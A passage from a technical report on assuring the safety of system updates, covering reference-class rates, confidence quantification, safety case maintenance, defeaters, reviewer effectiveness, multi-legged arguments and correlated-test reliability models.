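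In a European project called ASSURANCE, seven teams separately analysed the risks of the same ammonia storage facility (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002). Their estimates of how often the same accident would happen differed widely. Each accident at the plant has only one true frequency, so if two estimates differ by a factor of 100, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of ten or more. The teams that used probabilities did largely agree on which accidents deserved the most attention, although they could all be wrong about the ranking. Their agreement is mildly encouraging for claims of improvement, because saying that an update is no worse than the old version is a comparison, and a mistake that affects both versions equally will often cancel out.

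### Choosing the reference class

Each of these rates comes from a reference class, the group of past cases an assessor uses to estimate a frequency for the present one. A change to a car's braking software is a software change, a change to a braking system, a change by a particular supplier and a change approved under a particular procedure. Each of these groups has its own rate of harm, and mathematics alone cannot determine which one to use.

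The data from Ren and colleagues show how much the choice can matter. Recalls affected 4.8% of all AI-enabled devices, 2.1% of those that were purely software and 12.1% of those that combined software with hardware. The rate was 2.6% among devices with a reported clinical study and 7.8% among those without one. The manufacturer of a combined product with a clinical study could therefore accurately quote a recall rate of 12.1%, 4.8% or 2.6%.

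Narrower classes are more relevant but contain fewer cases. Six of the devices were implants, and two of those (33%) had recalls. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 70%. Ren and colleagues avoided choosing a single class by fitting a statistical model to all the characteristics together. In that model, combined products had 4.45 times the recall hazard of pure software. But only 43 devices had been recalled, so the 95% interval for this ratio is wide, from 1.92 to 10.66.

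For updates, the natural choice is the developer's own record of similar changes under the same approval procedure. Suppose that none of the last n such changes did harm, and that the assessor began with no opinion, treating every possible rate of harm as equally likely. The probability that the next change is harmless is then

φ = (n + 1) / (n + 2).

It takes 18 harmless changes to justify a φ of 95%, 98 to justify 99% and 998 to justify 99.9%. An assessor who is unwilling to assume anything beforehand needs more, about 300 harmless changes by the zero-failure formula from the start of this report, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% do harm.

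Few developers will have made 300 comparable changes to one safety-critical system. Those who have should leave recent changes out of the count, because their faults may not have appeared yet. Half of the recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' data were recalled more than 458 days after approval. Leaving out the oldest changes can also be justified, because developers tend to tighten their procedures after a failure, and the failure is then weaker evidence about the new procedure. But the same justification is available after every failure, so a developer who accepts it each time will never count any failures.

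Pooling records from several companies would give a larger sample, but the companies would first have to agree on what counts as a change and what counts as harm. One company may release 50 small corrections as a single version while another releases the same 50 one at a time. The second will appear to have a lower rate of harmful changes even if both make the same mistakes.

### Whether confidence can be a number

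Where no good record exists, some assessors try to calculate φ from the safety case itself. They assign a degree of confidence to each piece of evidence and combine these step by step into a confidence in the main claim. Graydon and Holloway (2017), in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments*, reviewed such methods and showed that they can produce implausible results. They also objected that the methods' inventors had usually offered one worked example with a reasonable-looking answer, when the methods needed an experiment or a comparison with past projects. They concluded that nobody should base a decision about a critical system on such methods until someone has validated them.

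Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, make similar complaints, although they want the approach to succeed. It is hard to justify accepting a confidence of 0.93 but not 0.92. The methods can also take a lot of work. One method based on Dempster–Shafer theory, which allows an assessor to leave some belief uncommitted, needs four numbers for each item of evidence and at least three for each step of the argument. A safety case with 100 items and 50 steps would need at least 550 separate judgements. Few of the methods can account for defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument might be wrong.

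They also worry that non-experts will read 0.93 confidence as a 7% chance of system failure. This misreading is understandable, since 7% can be close to the upper bound on the chance that a new system fails on its first demand.

Their proposed remedy, Certus, is a small language in which assessors express confidence in words. Each word stands for a fuzzy set, a range with blurred edges. In one example, "high" fully covers confidence from 0.6 to 0.8 and partly covers confidence from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.8 to 0.9. Assessors then write rules for combining the words, such as one that sets confidence in a claim to low whenever confidence in either of its supports is low.

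Certus can produce implausible results. Its one built-in rule scores each word from 0 for "zero" to 6 for "certain" and averages the scores. Suppose a claim needs two supports, and the assessor is certain of one and has zero confidence in the other. The average is 3, so the rule gives "medium" confidence in the claim, when it should be zero. The assessor could write a better rule, and a reviewer could spot the bad one more easily than in a page of equations. But Diemert and Weber demonstrate the language on a worked example from the car industry, so it still needs to be validated.

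The words are also too coarse for the decision that φ has to support. A φ between 0.5 and 0.9 leaves 10% to 50% doubt, far too much for most safety-critical systems. Assessors can define narrower sets, but then they again struggle to choose between 0.98 and 0.99.

Those who defend numbers reply that a decision implies one whether or not anybody writes it down. Suppose that an update would prevent one death a year if the improvement claim is true and cause 19 a year if it is false (the figures are invented). Approving it reduces the expected number of deaths only if

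φ · 1 > (1 − φ) · 19,

which means that φ must be above 95%. A regulator who approves the update in order to save lives is therefore acting as if φ were above 95%. I would add that the regulator may have no good grounds for acting that way.

 The inequality shows what the decision requires, and evidence still has to show that the requirement holds.

Their other reply is that a bound is often enough. Salako and colleagues give an example in which a company has tested a self-driving car in one city and wants to use it in another. The company is 90% confident that the car meets its engineering goal in each city, and it has some confidence φ that the second city is no harder. If φ is anywhere between 10% and 90%, the car must drive the same number of clean miles in the second city, so an assessor who is unsure whether φ is 50% or 85% does not have to choose.

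Graydon and Holloway's criticism applies to methods that calculate φ from the parts of an argument, not to estimates of φ from the outcomes of past changes, which Salako and colleagues recommend. Those estimates, however, depend on the reference class. Salako and colleagues acknowledge that finding a good value may require searching extensive logs of old projects, and suggest first working out whether the extra confidence would be worth the effort. They also warn assessors against trying several formal versions of an improvement claim and keeping the one with the best result, which they call "unethical and dangerous". The same warning applies to reference classes, and the simplest protection is to make the developer name the class before anyone counts the failures in it.

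In the two-city example, the exact value of φ matters only above 90%, when fewer than one comparable change in ten does harm. Jones's 7% for ordinary repairs would just meet that condition. The rates of incorrect fixes that Yin and colleagues found would meet it only if many of those fixes failed to help but did no harm.

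## Finding false assumptions in a safety case

An assessor can use the record of past changes to estimate how often similar changes do harm, but not to identify which assumption behind the present change is false. Engineers look for that assumption by tracing the change through the safety case to identify every statement it puts in doubt, and by searching for defeaters, including ones unrelated to the change.

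### Recording assumptions

Reviewers cannot check an assumption that the designer never wrote down. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid report that many safety cases left their assumptions implicit, so anyone assessing a change first had to work out what they were. They propose drawing the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The diagram starts from a goal, which is a claim about the system. A strategy shows how engineers have divided the goal into smaller ones, and a solution at the bottom refers to the evidence. Assumptions and other context, such as an aircraft's operating limits, appear at the side, and a separate kind of arrow links them to the goals that depend on them.

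One example is a buzzer in British trains that warns of a signal at danger. The safety argument assumes that drivers will act on the warning. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it by reflex, which would make the assumption false even though the train hasn't changed. If the diagram includes this assumption, engineers can see which goals depend on it and compare it with records of how drivers respond.

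A GSN diagram for the 737 MAX would have shown the original 0.6-degree limit on MCAS as context for Boeing's hazard rating. Raising the limit would then have marked the rating for review, though someone would still have had to do the review properly.

### Tracing a change

Kelly and McDermid divide the work into five steps. Engineers recognise that something has changed, mark the parts of the diagram it challenges, follow the arrows to see what else might be affected, choose a remedy, and repair the argument from the top down. They always start from a requirement, a piece of evidence or an item of context. For example, a regulator may add a rule, service records may contradict a predicted failure rate, or an operator may want to run a plant for longer than its designers intended.

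The arrows determine how far the doubt spreads. Doubt about a piece of evidence spreads to the goal it supports, then to the goal above that, and possibly to the top. If engineers reword a goal, they also have to check the evidence below it, which may not support the new wording. A change of context can spread furthest, because every goal below the one that cites the context inherits it.

In the main example, a reactor's shutdown system must respond within five seconds. An analysis of the program puts the slowest response at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool, which casts doubt on the analysis, the 2.7-second claim and possibly the five-second claim. The tests still support the five-second claim, so the engineers could leave the argument alone, but it would be weaker. They decide to repeat the analysis with a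 corrected tool. First, they check what else the analysis depends on and find an assumption about how long the processor takes to run each instruction. This assumption must still hold. If the new result is 2.9 seconds, they restate one goal and replace one piece of evidence, and the five-second claim stands.

These rules are designed to mark more parts than the change affects, and engineers then decide which marked parts are unaffected. Kelly and McDermid suggest recording the reason for each decision, because a wrong decision can hide the consequences of the change, as in Ladkin's sensor example.

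The diagram also omits links between pieces of evidence. For example, a fault tree may use failure rates from an earlier study of the components, and it becomes out of date if that study changes. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, propose giving each piece of evidence a version number and an input manifest, which lists the documents it came from and their versions. If the manifest lists one version of a document and the safety case cites a later version elsewhere, a program can flag the evidence as out of date. If the inputs also have manifests, the program could trace the evidence back to the original tests.

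Jaradat and Graydon give the example of a system that warns lorry drivers when fuel is low, since a lorry that runs out can lose its steering and brakes. Engineers simplify the software by moving the tasks of one part into another, and the design goes from version 1.0 to 1.1. The manifest for an earlier check, which showed that the program could not get stuck in a loop, still lists version 1.0, so the check needs repeating. They had not yet built or tested a tool to check manifests, and it could flag changes only to inputs that someone had listed. On Ariane 5, a manifest would have helped only if it had included the rocket's flight path.

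Kokaly, Salay and colleagues (2017), in *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems*, automate more of the tracing. Their algorithm compares models of the old and new systems, follows recorded links into the safety case, and marks each part for revision, rechecking or reuse. In their example, a car's sliding door may move only when the car is travelling at 15 km/h or less, and the engineers remove a backup switch that enforces the limit. The algorithm marks eight parts of the safety case for revision and four for rechecking.

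Kokaly and colleagues report that the algorithm misses no affected part if the recorded links are complete. They also suggest ways to reduce false alarms, some of which depend on engineers' judgement. If the door's software gains a third state, "stuck", besides "open" and "closed", a goal about open doors can stay as it is, but a goal about doors that are "not closed" needs revision because it now covers stuck doors too.

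### When a partial update is unsound

In *Is Current Incremental Safety Assurance Sound?*, Cassano, Grigorova and colleagues at McMaster University object to updating only the parts of a safety case that a change seems to affect. Most steps in a safety argument hold unless some further fact defeats them, and one argument may supply the fact that defeats another. This cannot happen in ordinary logic, where conclusions that follow from separate premises still follow when the premises are combined. A change to one component can also create a hazard somewhere else, because safety depends on how the components work together.

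Their main example is the ignition switch that led General Motors to recall 2.6 million cars. A small part in the switch offered too little resistance, so the key could slip from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, and in some cases the power steering, anti-lock brakes and airbags stopped working too, with fatal results. Cassano and colleagues think the car's software was probably designed on the assumption that a car in accessory mode was parked. Switching off the airbags is sensible in a parked car, where an accidental inflation could injure someone getting in. A company engineer later testified that the car was safe when the engine stopped, because the driver could still steer it to the side of the road. Each argument is reasonable alone, but a design that relies on both can leave a car travelling at speed without airbags. An engineer who checked the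 switch only against its own specification would have had no reason to think about airbags.

The objection also applies to long series of small changes. An all-metal hip implant reached the American market as "substantially equivalent" to one made of metal and plastic, then shed metal particles into patients' blood and tissue. It had a branching ancestry of 95 devices that went back more than five decades. Even a single line of 20 changes, each with a φ of 99%, leaves only about 82% confidence that every change was an improvement, if the errors are independent.

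Cassano and colleagues accept reuse if engineers can trace the effects of a change through the whole system, because starting again after every change would cost too much. They suggest that each piece of a safety case should state the conditions it relies on and what it guarantees when those conditions hold. The objection is therefore strong when a change creates a connection that nobody has recorded, but weak when engineers correct an analysis tool and the machine stays the same, as in the reactor example. New components are especially difficult because Kokaly and colleagues cannot yet detect when one requires new claims.

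### Defeaters and the doubt that remains

A search for defeaters can find such gaps because it does not depend on recorded links. In the reactor example, one defeater would be a recorded six-second response, which would show that the five-second claim is false. Another would be an inaccurate timer, which would undermine the test evidence. If the timer was accurate but the engineers ran the tests on an idle processor, the results would be correct, but the inference from them to a real emergency would be weak. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) calls an attack on a conclusion "rebutting" and an attack on the link between the support and the conclusion "undercutting". A claim may still be true after an undercutting attack, but the argument no longer gives a good reason to believe it.

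Eliminative argumentation builds confidence in a safety case by finding and removing defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. To find them, engineers add "unless" to each statement and complete the sentence. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that a drone's battery has enough charge for the flight, unless its monitor is uncalibrated. A recent calibration record would remove that defeater. Any defeater that the engineers cannot remove is a reason for less than full confidence.

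*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* leaves open whether removing a defeater should raise confidence or only restore it. The answer plausibly depends on whether the assessor had already allowed for the defeater. If so, removing it should raise confidence. If the defeater came as a surprise, removing it restores some of the lost confidence, but the surprise is a reason to suspect there are other defeaters.

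Assurance 2.0, a method from Bloomfield and Rushby, is stricter. While a defeater remains unresolved, the part of the argument it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. Engineers can refute the defeater, change the system or change the argument. If none of these works, they may accept a minor defeater as a residual doubt, but only after assessing how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be. If they cannot remove a significant defeater, the safety case has failed.

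*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* takes three categories of residual doubt from Bloomfield and Rushby and adds a fourth, contextual doubt:

- **Deductiveness doubt** concerns a step that does not strictly follow, such as an argument from a list of hazards that may be incomplete.
- **Evidential doubt** concerns the quality of the evidence, such as a small weakness that affects many tests.
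- **Interior doubt** concerns a step that is logically valid but unsound in this particular use.
- **Contextual doubt** concerns conditions outside the developer's control, such as a change in how other people behave.

Small doubts about the parts of an argument add up. In one argument fragment with seven parts, all of which must be true, the researchers needed 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall. With 100 such parts and no assumption about how the doubts are related, they would need 99.95% confidence in each.

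### Kinds of defeater

Reviewers can use a list of common defeaters as a prompt. Gohar and colleagues collected defeaters from six safety arguments and sorted them into seven categories. The examples here, lightly adapted, all concern drones:

| Category | Example of a defeater |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | The argument cites a new flight-control system without explaining why it is safer |
| Context | The wind is stronger than expected and drains the battery |
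| Validity of evidence | Tests of the maximum wind speed did not include turbulence |
| Requirements | Nobody required the self-check to cover the radio |
| Structure | The transmitter short-circuits and there is no backup |
| Adversary | Someone jams the radio signal |
| Uncertainty | Something unforeseen confuses the obstacle detector |

The first example matters for any update because people can easily mistake an upgraded system for a safer one. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap and that reviewers who follow a list may become less inventive.

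### One cause of doubt in several branches

A safety case drawn as a tree makes its branches look separate. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, describe a safety case that had already been issued when a piece of test equipment was found to have been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every result obtained with the equipment, across much of the tree, and the diagram did not show which results those were.

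Their remedy is to label each piece of evidence with its author, its approver, the equipment used and the relevant dates. A program can then lower confidence in everything that shares a label and recalculate confidence in the top claim. They tried this on an artificial safety case for a train-control system, with 105 claims, strategies and pieces of evidence. The program found that one person had approved a 29-page report in under three hours. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports, and lowering confidence in everything she approved cut confidence in the top claim by about 68%. That drop is a reason to check her work, but it doesn't show that any of it is wrong.

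Shared causes of error do the most harm where an argument relies on diverse evidence. Suppose that two sets of tests support the same claim, that either would be enough, and that each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the two are independent, the chance that both mislead is 1%. Now suppose they share an instrument with a 5% chance of being faulty, which would make both misleading, and that separate causes make up the rest of each 10%. The chance that both mislead rises to about 5.3%, so adding the second set of tests only roughly halves the chance of being misled. If the claim needed both results to be right, sharing the instrument would help slightly, because the errors would tend to coincide and the chance of at least one misleading result would fall from 19% to about 15%.

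The method can find only causes that someone has recorded, and Hobbs and colleagues call the list of possible causes "potentially endless". They also point out that a careless approver could avoid the warning by leaving a report unread for two days before signing it.

### An example: adding a braking monitor

In the train-control example, an independent monitor stops the train if the main computer gives an unsafe command. This protects the train from its own computer but leaves it standing on the line, where another train might hit it. A braking monitor in a car raises a similar problem.

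Suppose version A of a car steers and brakes by itself on motorways while a human driver supervises. Version B adds a monitor that has its own radar and can apply the brakes without the main computer. The developers argue that B is no less safe than A, because the monitor can only add braking that A would have missed.

A's safety case has four main goals: the car brakes in time for obstacles, it does not brake hard without reason, commands reach the brakes quickly, and the driver steps in when the car misses something. The context for all four is that only the main computer and the driver can operate the brakes. This is false because the monitor can also operate them, so the engineers mark all four goals and review each one.

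The evidence for the first goal still holds if the monitor does not change the original braking. The tests for the second goal covered only the main computer, so they don't measure the monitor's false alarms. The manifest for the third goal's timing analysis lists the old version of the car's internal network, so a program flags the analysis. The evidence for the fourth goal comes from drivers who knew that the car had no monitor. A trace that followed only links between components would have missed this goal, because no wire or message connects the monitor to the driver's attention. The engineers must also add goals for the monitor itself, for example that a failed radar does not cause sudden braking.

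They then search for defeaters:

| Assumption | Defeater | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor brakes only when a collision is near | It mistakes an overhead sign for a stopped lorry | Claim |
| The main computer's commands arrive as fast as before | The monitor's messages delay them on the shared network | Claim |
| Drivers supervise as closely as before | They trust the monitor and look away more often | Claim |
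| Traffic behind can stop in time | The tests used two-second gaps, but many drivers follow more closely | Inference from the tests to real roads |
| The measured braking distances are correct | The same faulty range finder measured all of them | Evidence |
| The radar and the older sensors fail independently | Heavy spray blinds both | Inference from separate failure rates to a joint rate |
| B will drive in the same conditions as A | The company allows higher speeds because the car now has a monitor | Claim |

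The failure in heavy spray does not undermine the claim that B improves on A, because A would have failed too, as with the reactor monitor that shared a sensor. Any of the others could make B worse than A or remove the evidence that B is no worse.

Engineers also have to consider defeaters together. Suppose that A's computer misses ten obstacles per million kilometres and the driver catches nine of them, which leaves one collision. In B, the monitor catches eight of the ten. The following figures are invented and treat all collisions as equally bad:

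| What happens in B | Collisions per million km |
|---|---|
| Drivers still catch nine in ten of the rest, and there are no false alarms | 0.2 |
| False alarms cause 0.5 collisions | 0.7 |
| Drivers catch only six in ten of the rest | 0.8 |
| Both problems occur | 1.3 |

With either problem alone, B is still safer than A, but the two together make B 30% more dangerous. A reviewer who assessed each defeater separately could judge both tolerable. This would be the fault Cassano and colleagues describe, in which two acceptable arguments do not add up to an acceptable system.

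Engineers could record the problem of driver attention on a Defeater Card, a form that Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, designed after reviewing 46 papers. The middle column below gives the fields of the form, and the right-hand column shows how an engineer might fill it in:

| Section | Fields | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Identifier, tag, type, version, date, status | Contextual defeater, first version, still open |
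| What? | Affected claim or evidence, description, source | Drivers may supervise less closely than the safety case assumes; raised in an internal review |
| Why? | Rationale, underlying assumptions, severity | The evidence comes from drivers of A; severe if the monitor also gives false alarms |
| Who? | Automated tools, people and their expertise | A specialist in human behaviour; no automated tool |
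| When? | Trigger, frequency, stage of the system's life | Once drivers have seen the monitor work; continuous; in service |
| Where? | Component, operating context | The driver and the monitor; motorways |
| How? | Monitoring and mitigation, their reliability, limitations, residual risk | A cabin camera tracks the driver's gaze; sunglasses may confuse it; some inattention will remain |
| Comments | Notes | Reassess together with the false-alarm defeater |

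The entry under "When?" matters most for this defeater, because a test before release would probably not reveal it. The card gives later engineers a reason to check again after some months of use. It also records the reasons for dismissing a defeater, which a finished safety case may omit. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which developers record many trivial defeaters and leave out the serious ones, so that the safety case looks thoroughly tested.

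### Whether reviews find real errors

A review that finds nothing should raise confidence only if the reviewers would probably have found an error had there been one. Let p be the probability, before the review, that the safety case contains a serious false assumption, and d the probability that the review finds such an assumption if it exists. If reviewers never raise false alarms, the doubt that remains after a clean review is

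p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If the probability of an error before review (p) is 10%, a clean review reduces it to about 1.1% if the reviewers would find nine errors in ten, 5.3% if they would find half, and 9.1% if they would find a tenth. The value of a clean review therefore depends mainly on the share of errors the reviewers would find (d).

The published methods come with little evidence about d. Kelly and McDermid demonstrate their method on worked examples, as do Kokaly and colleagues. Gohar and colleagues leave user tests of both the taxonomy and the cards to future work. For logical fallacies, their taxonomy uses a classification that Greenwell and colleagues published in 2006. Such classifications help reviewers recognise mistakes, but they can't show how many reviewers overlook. To measure that, researchers would have to plant known errors in safety cases and count how many of them reviewers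 find with and without each method.

Individual cases are weaker evidence because they can show that outside review can find a serious error, but not how often it does. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, outside reviewers of a missile-defence system found a risk of accidental launch, and one person involved attributed this to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

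Researchers have also asked language models to propose defeaters. Gohar and colleagues describe the results as promising, but say the trials covered only some kinds of defeater, the models sometimes invented problems, and people still had to judge the output. An invented problem mainly wastes a reviewer's time, so even a fairly unreliable model may be useful for suggestions. But if the model finds no problems, that is only weak evidence that there are none.

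*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* instead had language models estimate the probability that a known defeater is true. The researchers ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, in 40 expert roles. The copies gave estimates, saw a summary of one another's answers and estimated again, for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions, their estimates were better calibrated than those of the public forecasting site Metaculus, meaning their probabilities matched the observed frequencies more closely. The copies also assessed eight defeaters to a safety case about AI and cyberattacks, giving seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73% and the eighth 19%.

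The estimates varied little when the researchers repeated the process, but they could still be inaccurate, because fifty copies of one model share the same training and are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Good calibration on questions about world events is also only indirect evidence of good judgement about safety cases.

### The criticism that safety cases confirm what their authors believe

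Critics say that people who write safety cases look for evidence that the system is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. Hawkins discusses two influential versions of this criticism. Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, found that its safety case had missed the main dangers and was essentially a paperwork exercise. He also concluded that a competent safety case would have saved the aircraft. The engineer Nancy Leveson objects that people start by presuming the system is safe, and often write the case after the design is finished, when it can no longer influence the system.

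Hawkins, of the University of York, accepts these criticisms of current practice but thinks a better process can answer them without new notation. His method has six stages. Engineers first propose one level of the argument, such as dividing the safety of an insulin pump into the risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. In the next three stages, they look for challenges to that level and deal with them before adding more detail. Independent reviewers examine the case in the fifth stage, possibly several times during development, and the sixth is for deciding when a change to the system or its use requires an update to the safety case. The engineers treat each claim as a proposal they may have to withdraw, and they challenge it early enough to change the design.

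He also separates arguments about risk from arguments about confidence. For example, the claim that an alarm detects a blocked tube belongs in the risk argument, while the competence of the people who tested the alarm belongs in the confidence argument. This makes it harder to hide a missing safeguard behind pages about good procedures. The method answers Leveson's objection about timing, but it answers the one about bias less fully, because the engineers who make a claim may also be the ones who challenge it. The insulin pump example is simplified, so it cannot show whether real teams would find more errors with this method.

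*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends having people review a safety case with the explicit aim of finding flaws. The developers first criticise their own case, partly by imagining that it has failed and asking why. Colleagues from outside the team then challenge it, followed by independent reviewers. The researchers compare this to a trial, in which the prosecution and the defence are biased in opposite directions. The comparison has limits, since developers usually know the system much better than their challengers and may control what the challengers see.

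Two reviewers who work separately can roughly estimate how many defeaters they have both missed. Suppose one finds 12, the other finds ten, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's defeaters, so perhaps half of all defeaters, which suggests a total of about 20. Together they found 16, leaving about four. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to notice the same things. If they had nine defeaters in common instead of six, the estimate would be that almost none remain, even if the overlap was larger only because they had similar training.

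## Limiting the harm if an assumption is false

Some false assumptions will get past any review, so developers also need ways to limit the damage. They can add a backup to the main argument, recalculate the risk under different assumptions, release the update in stages, and monitor it in service so that they can withdraw it if necessary. Each of these measures also relies on assumptions.

### Backup arguments

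A backup argument supports a weaker safety bound that should hold even if the main argument is wrong. Suppose the main argument for an update combines A's long record with an improvement claim, and gives 90% confidence that B's pfd is at most one in a million. By the earlier calculation, the remaining 10% doubt means B could have about a 10% chance of failing on its next demand.

Now suppose that the developers also test B itself. An assessor who starts with no opinion and sees about 6,900 tests without a failure can be 99.9% confident that the pfd is at most one in 1,000. With both arguments, the upper bound on the expected pfd is

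0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.099 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.0011.

This is about 90 times lower than the bound from the main argument alone. Most of what remains comes from the 0.1% chance that both claims are false.

If B's pfd is above one in 1,000, it is also above one in a million, so the 0.1% chance of the first is part of the 10% chance of the second. An assessor who learns that the main claim is false should therefore lower their confidence in the backup claim from 99.9% to 99%. That is still high, because the tests used neither A's record nor the improvement claim. But the tests do assume that the test demands resemble real ones, that the results are independent, and that whoever judged the results could recognise a failure.

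Some regulators already ask for more than one argument. A British defence standard suggested combining a logical proof of correctness with statistical testing. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for two "legs", one about the quality of development and the other made up of independent checks, according to Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*.

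### Two arguments with a common assumption

A second argument helps less if the same mistake could undermine both. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, calculated how much less it helps for an idealised system that must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. One argument is a proof that the program meets its specification. The other is that an oracle (a person or program that decides whether each result is right) found no failures in 4,602 tests. They assume the worst case, in which any program passes the proof if the specification is wrong, and a faulty oracle accepts every result.

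In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, the specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being right. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong 4% of the time, but Littlewood and Wright suppose 10%, which could easily be true if engineers wrote the oracle from the specification. The table gives the remaining doubt that the system meets its requirement. Its figures for the independent case, which they plot on a graph, come from their formula.

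| Evidence | Errors independent | Errors linked |
|---|---|---|
| Proof only | 12% | 12% |
| Tests only | 6.6% | 7.4% |
| Both | 3.2% | 6.2% |

Adding the proof to the tests halves the doubt if the errors are independent, but reduces it by only about a sixth if they are linked. In the linked case, multiplying the two separate doubts would give 0.9%, which is about seven times too low.

The effect is much larger in another example, where the proof never passes a faulty program when the specification is right, and there is a 20% chance that the specification is wrong. The remaining doubt is 0.022% if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, but 9.8%, about 450 times as much, if the oracle is always wrong in those cases. An assessor therefore needs to ask where the oracle came from as well as how likely each document is to contain a mistake.

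Littlewood and Wright also found that good test results can lower confidence. They describe an assessor who expects a pfd of about four in 10,000, and so should see about seven failures in 17,921 tests. When none appear, luck is a poor explanation, and the assessor's probability that the oracle is faulty rises from 0.6% to 47%. This assessor also believes that a faulty oracle often goes with a wrong specification and a very unsafe system, so confidence in the requirement falls from 99.6% to 66.8%. Littlewood and Wright used a computer search to find beliefs that produce this effect, and they take no position on whether real experts reason this way. Developers can guard against a faulty oracle by planting known faults in the program and checking that the oracle detects them.

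### Stress-testing the assumptions

Analysts can also prepare for a false assumption by changing it and recalculating the risk. The risk researcher Terje Aven calls the danger that an assumption fails "assumption deviation risk". To assess it, an analyst estimates how far reality might differ from the assumption, how likely each difference is, and how it would change the result. Aven also asks how much knowledge supports these estimates, because a probability based on a large study deserves more trust than the same probability based on a guess.

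The car with an added braking monitor provides an example. Version A has one collision per million kilometres. In version B, the monitor leaves two obstacles per million kilometres for the driver to catch, and its false alarms cause 0.5 collisions. The developers assume that drivers will still catch nine in ten of the obstacles left to them. All the figures are invented, including these probabilities:

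| Obstacles that drivers catch | Probability | B's collisions per million km |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10, as assumed | 60% | 0.7 |
| 8 in 10 | 25% | 0.9 |
| 7 in 10 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 5 in 10 | 5% | 1.5 |

B's expected number of collisions is 0.83, so on average it is an improvement. But there is a 15% chance that B is worse than A, which limits φ to 85%. According to the calculation, B stops being an improvement if drivers catch fewer than 7.5 in ten, and the developers can watch for this once the car is in use.

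A stress test helps only if it covers the right assumptions over a wide enough range. Boeing assumed that 737 MAX pilots would react within four seconds. An analyst who tried three and five seconds would have found stabilizer movements of about 0.8 and 1.35 degrees. The stabilizer would have moved the full 2.5 degrees only if a pilot took more than nine seconds to react, as Boeing's own test pilot had.

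### Doubt about independent tests

The assumption of independent tests is harder to vary because it is built into the formula. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, replaced it with a stated amount of doubt. Their model has two numbers: x, the pfd, and λ, the probability that one failure follows another. The chance that a system passes n tests in a row is

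(1 − x) · (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

If λ equals x, a failure doesn't change the chance that the next test fails, and the formula becomes the usual (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is higher, failures come in clusters, and so do successes. If λ is 1, the chance of passing every test is 1 − x, however many tests there are. A system with a pfd just above one in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.9999 of passing a million tests.

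Successes might cluster because all the tests are easy or because a faulty oracle accepts every result. More tests of the same kind would not reveal either problem.

One of Salako and Zhao's example assessors is 63% confident before testing that the pfd is at most one in 10,000. The next table applies their formula to this assessor, first with no doubt about independence and then with a 5% chance that the results are positively correlated:

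| Tests without a failure | Confidence if tests are surely independent | Lowest confidence with 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 22,000 | 96% | 83% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 17% |

Confidence peaks at about 83% and then falls towards zero as the number of passed tests grows. If the tests are independent, a system that fits the assessor's initial beliefs has only about a 9% chance of passing 100,000 of them. An inadequate system with perfectly clustered results almost always passes them all, and the assessor gives such systems a 5% probability. After 100,000 passes, the odds in favour of an adequate system are therefore about nine to five, or 65%. Further tests reduce the 9% but not the 5%, so confidence keeps falling.

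Salako and Zhao found that allowing for negative correlation, where a failure makes the next one less likely, has no visible effect when every test succeeds. An assessor can therefore concentrate on ruling out easy tests and faulty oracles. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* reports that in some cases a perfect record gives less confidence than a record with some failures. This is partly because isolated failures are evidence against clustering and show that the oracle can detect a failure.

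Salako and Zhao recommend the same approach for other assumptions. The assessor replaces the model with a slightly more general one that includes the original as a special case, then checks whether the answer changes. If it hardly changes, the assumption does little harm. If it changes a lot, the assessor needs evidence for the assumption before relying on it. Someone still has to justify the 5%, and even Salako and Zhao's more general model cannot represent software updates that add or remove faults, or failures that become more common at certain times of year.

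### How safe operation can permit more operation

In a staged release, developers put an update into use on a small scale and expand only if the results are good. The 2022 work by Bishop and colleagues gives a rule for how fast to expand. Let P be the probability, before release, that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. If it does have one, let y be the chance that it would have survived its operation so far. Its chance of surviving k times as much operation again is then yᵏ. The assessor's confidence that there will be no accident in that further operation is

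(P + (1 − P)yᵏ⁺¹) / (P + (1 − P)y).

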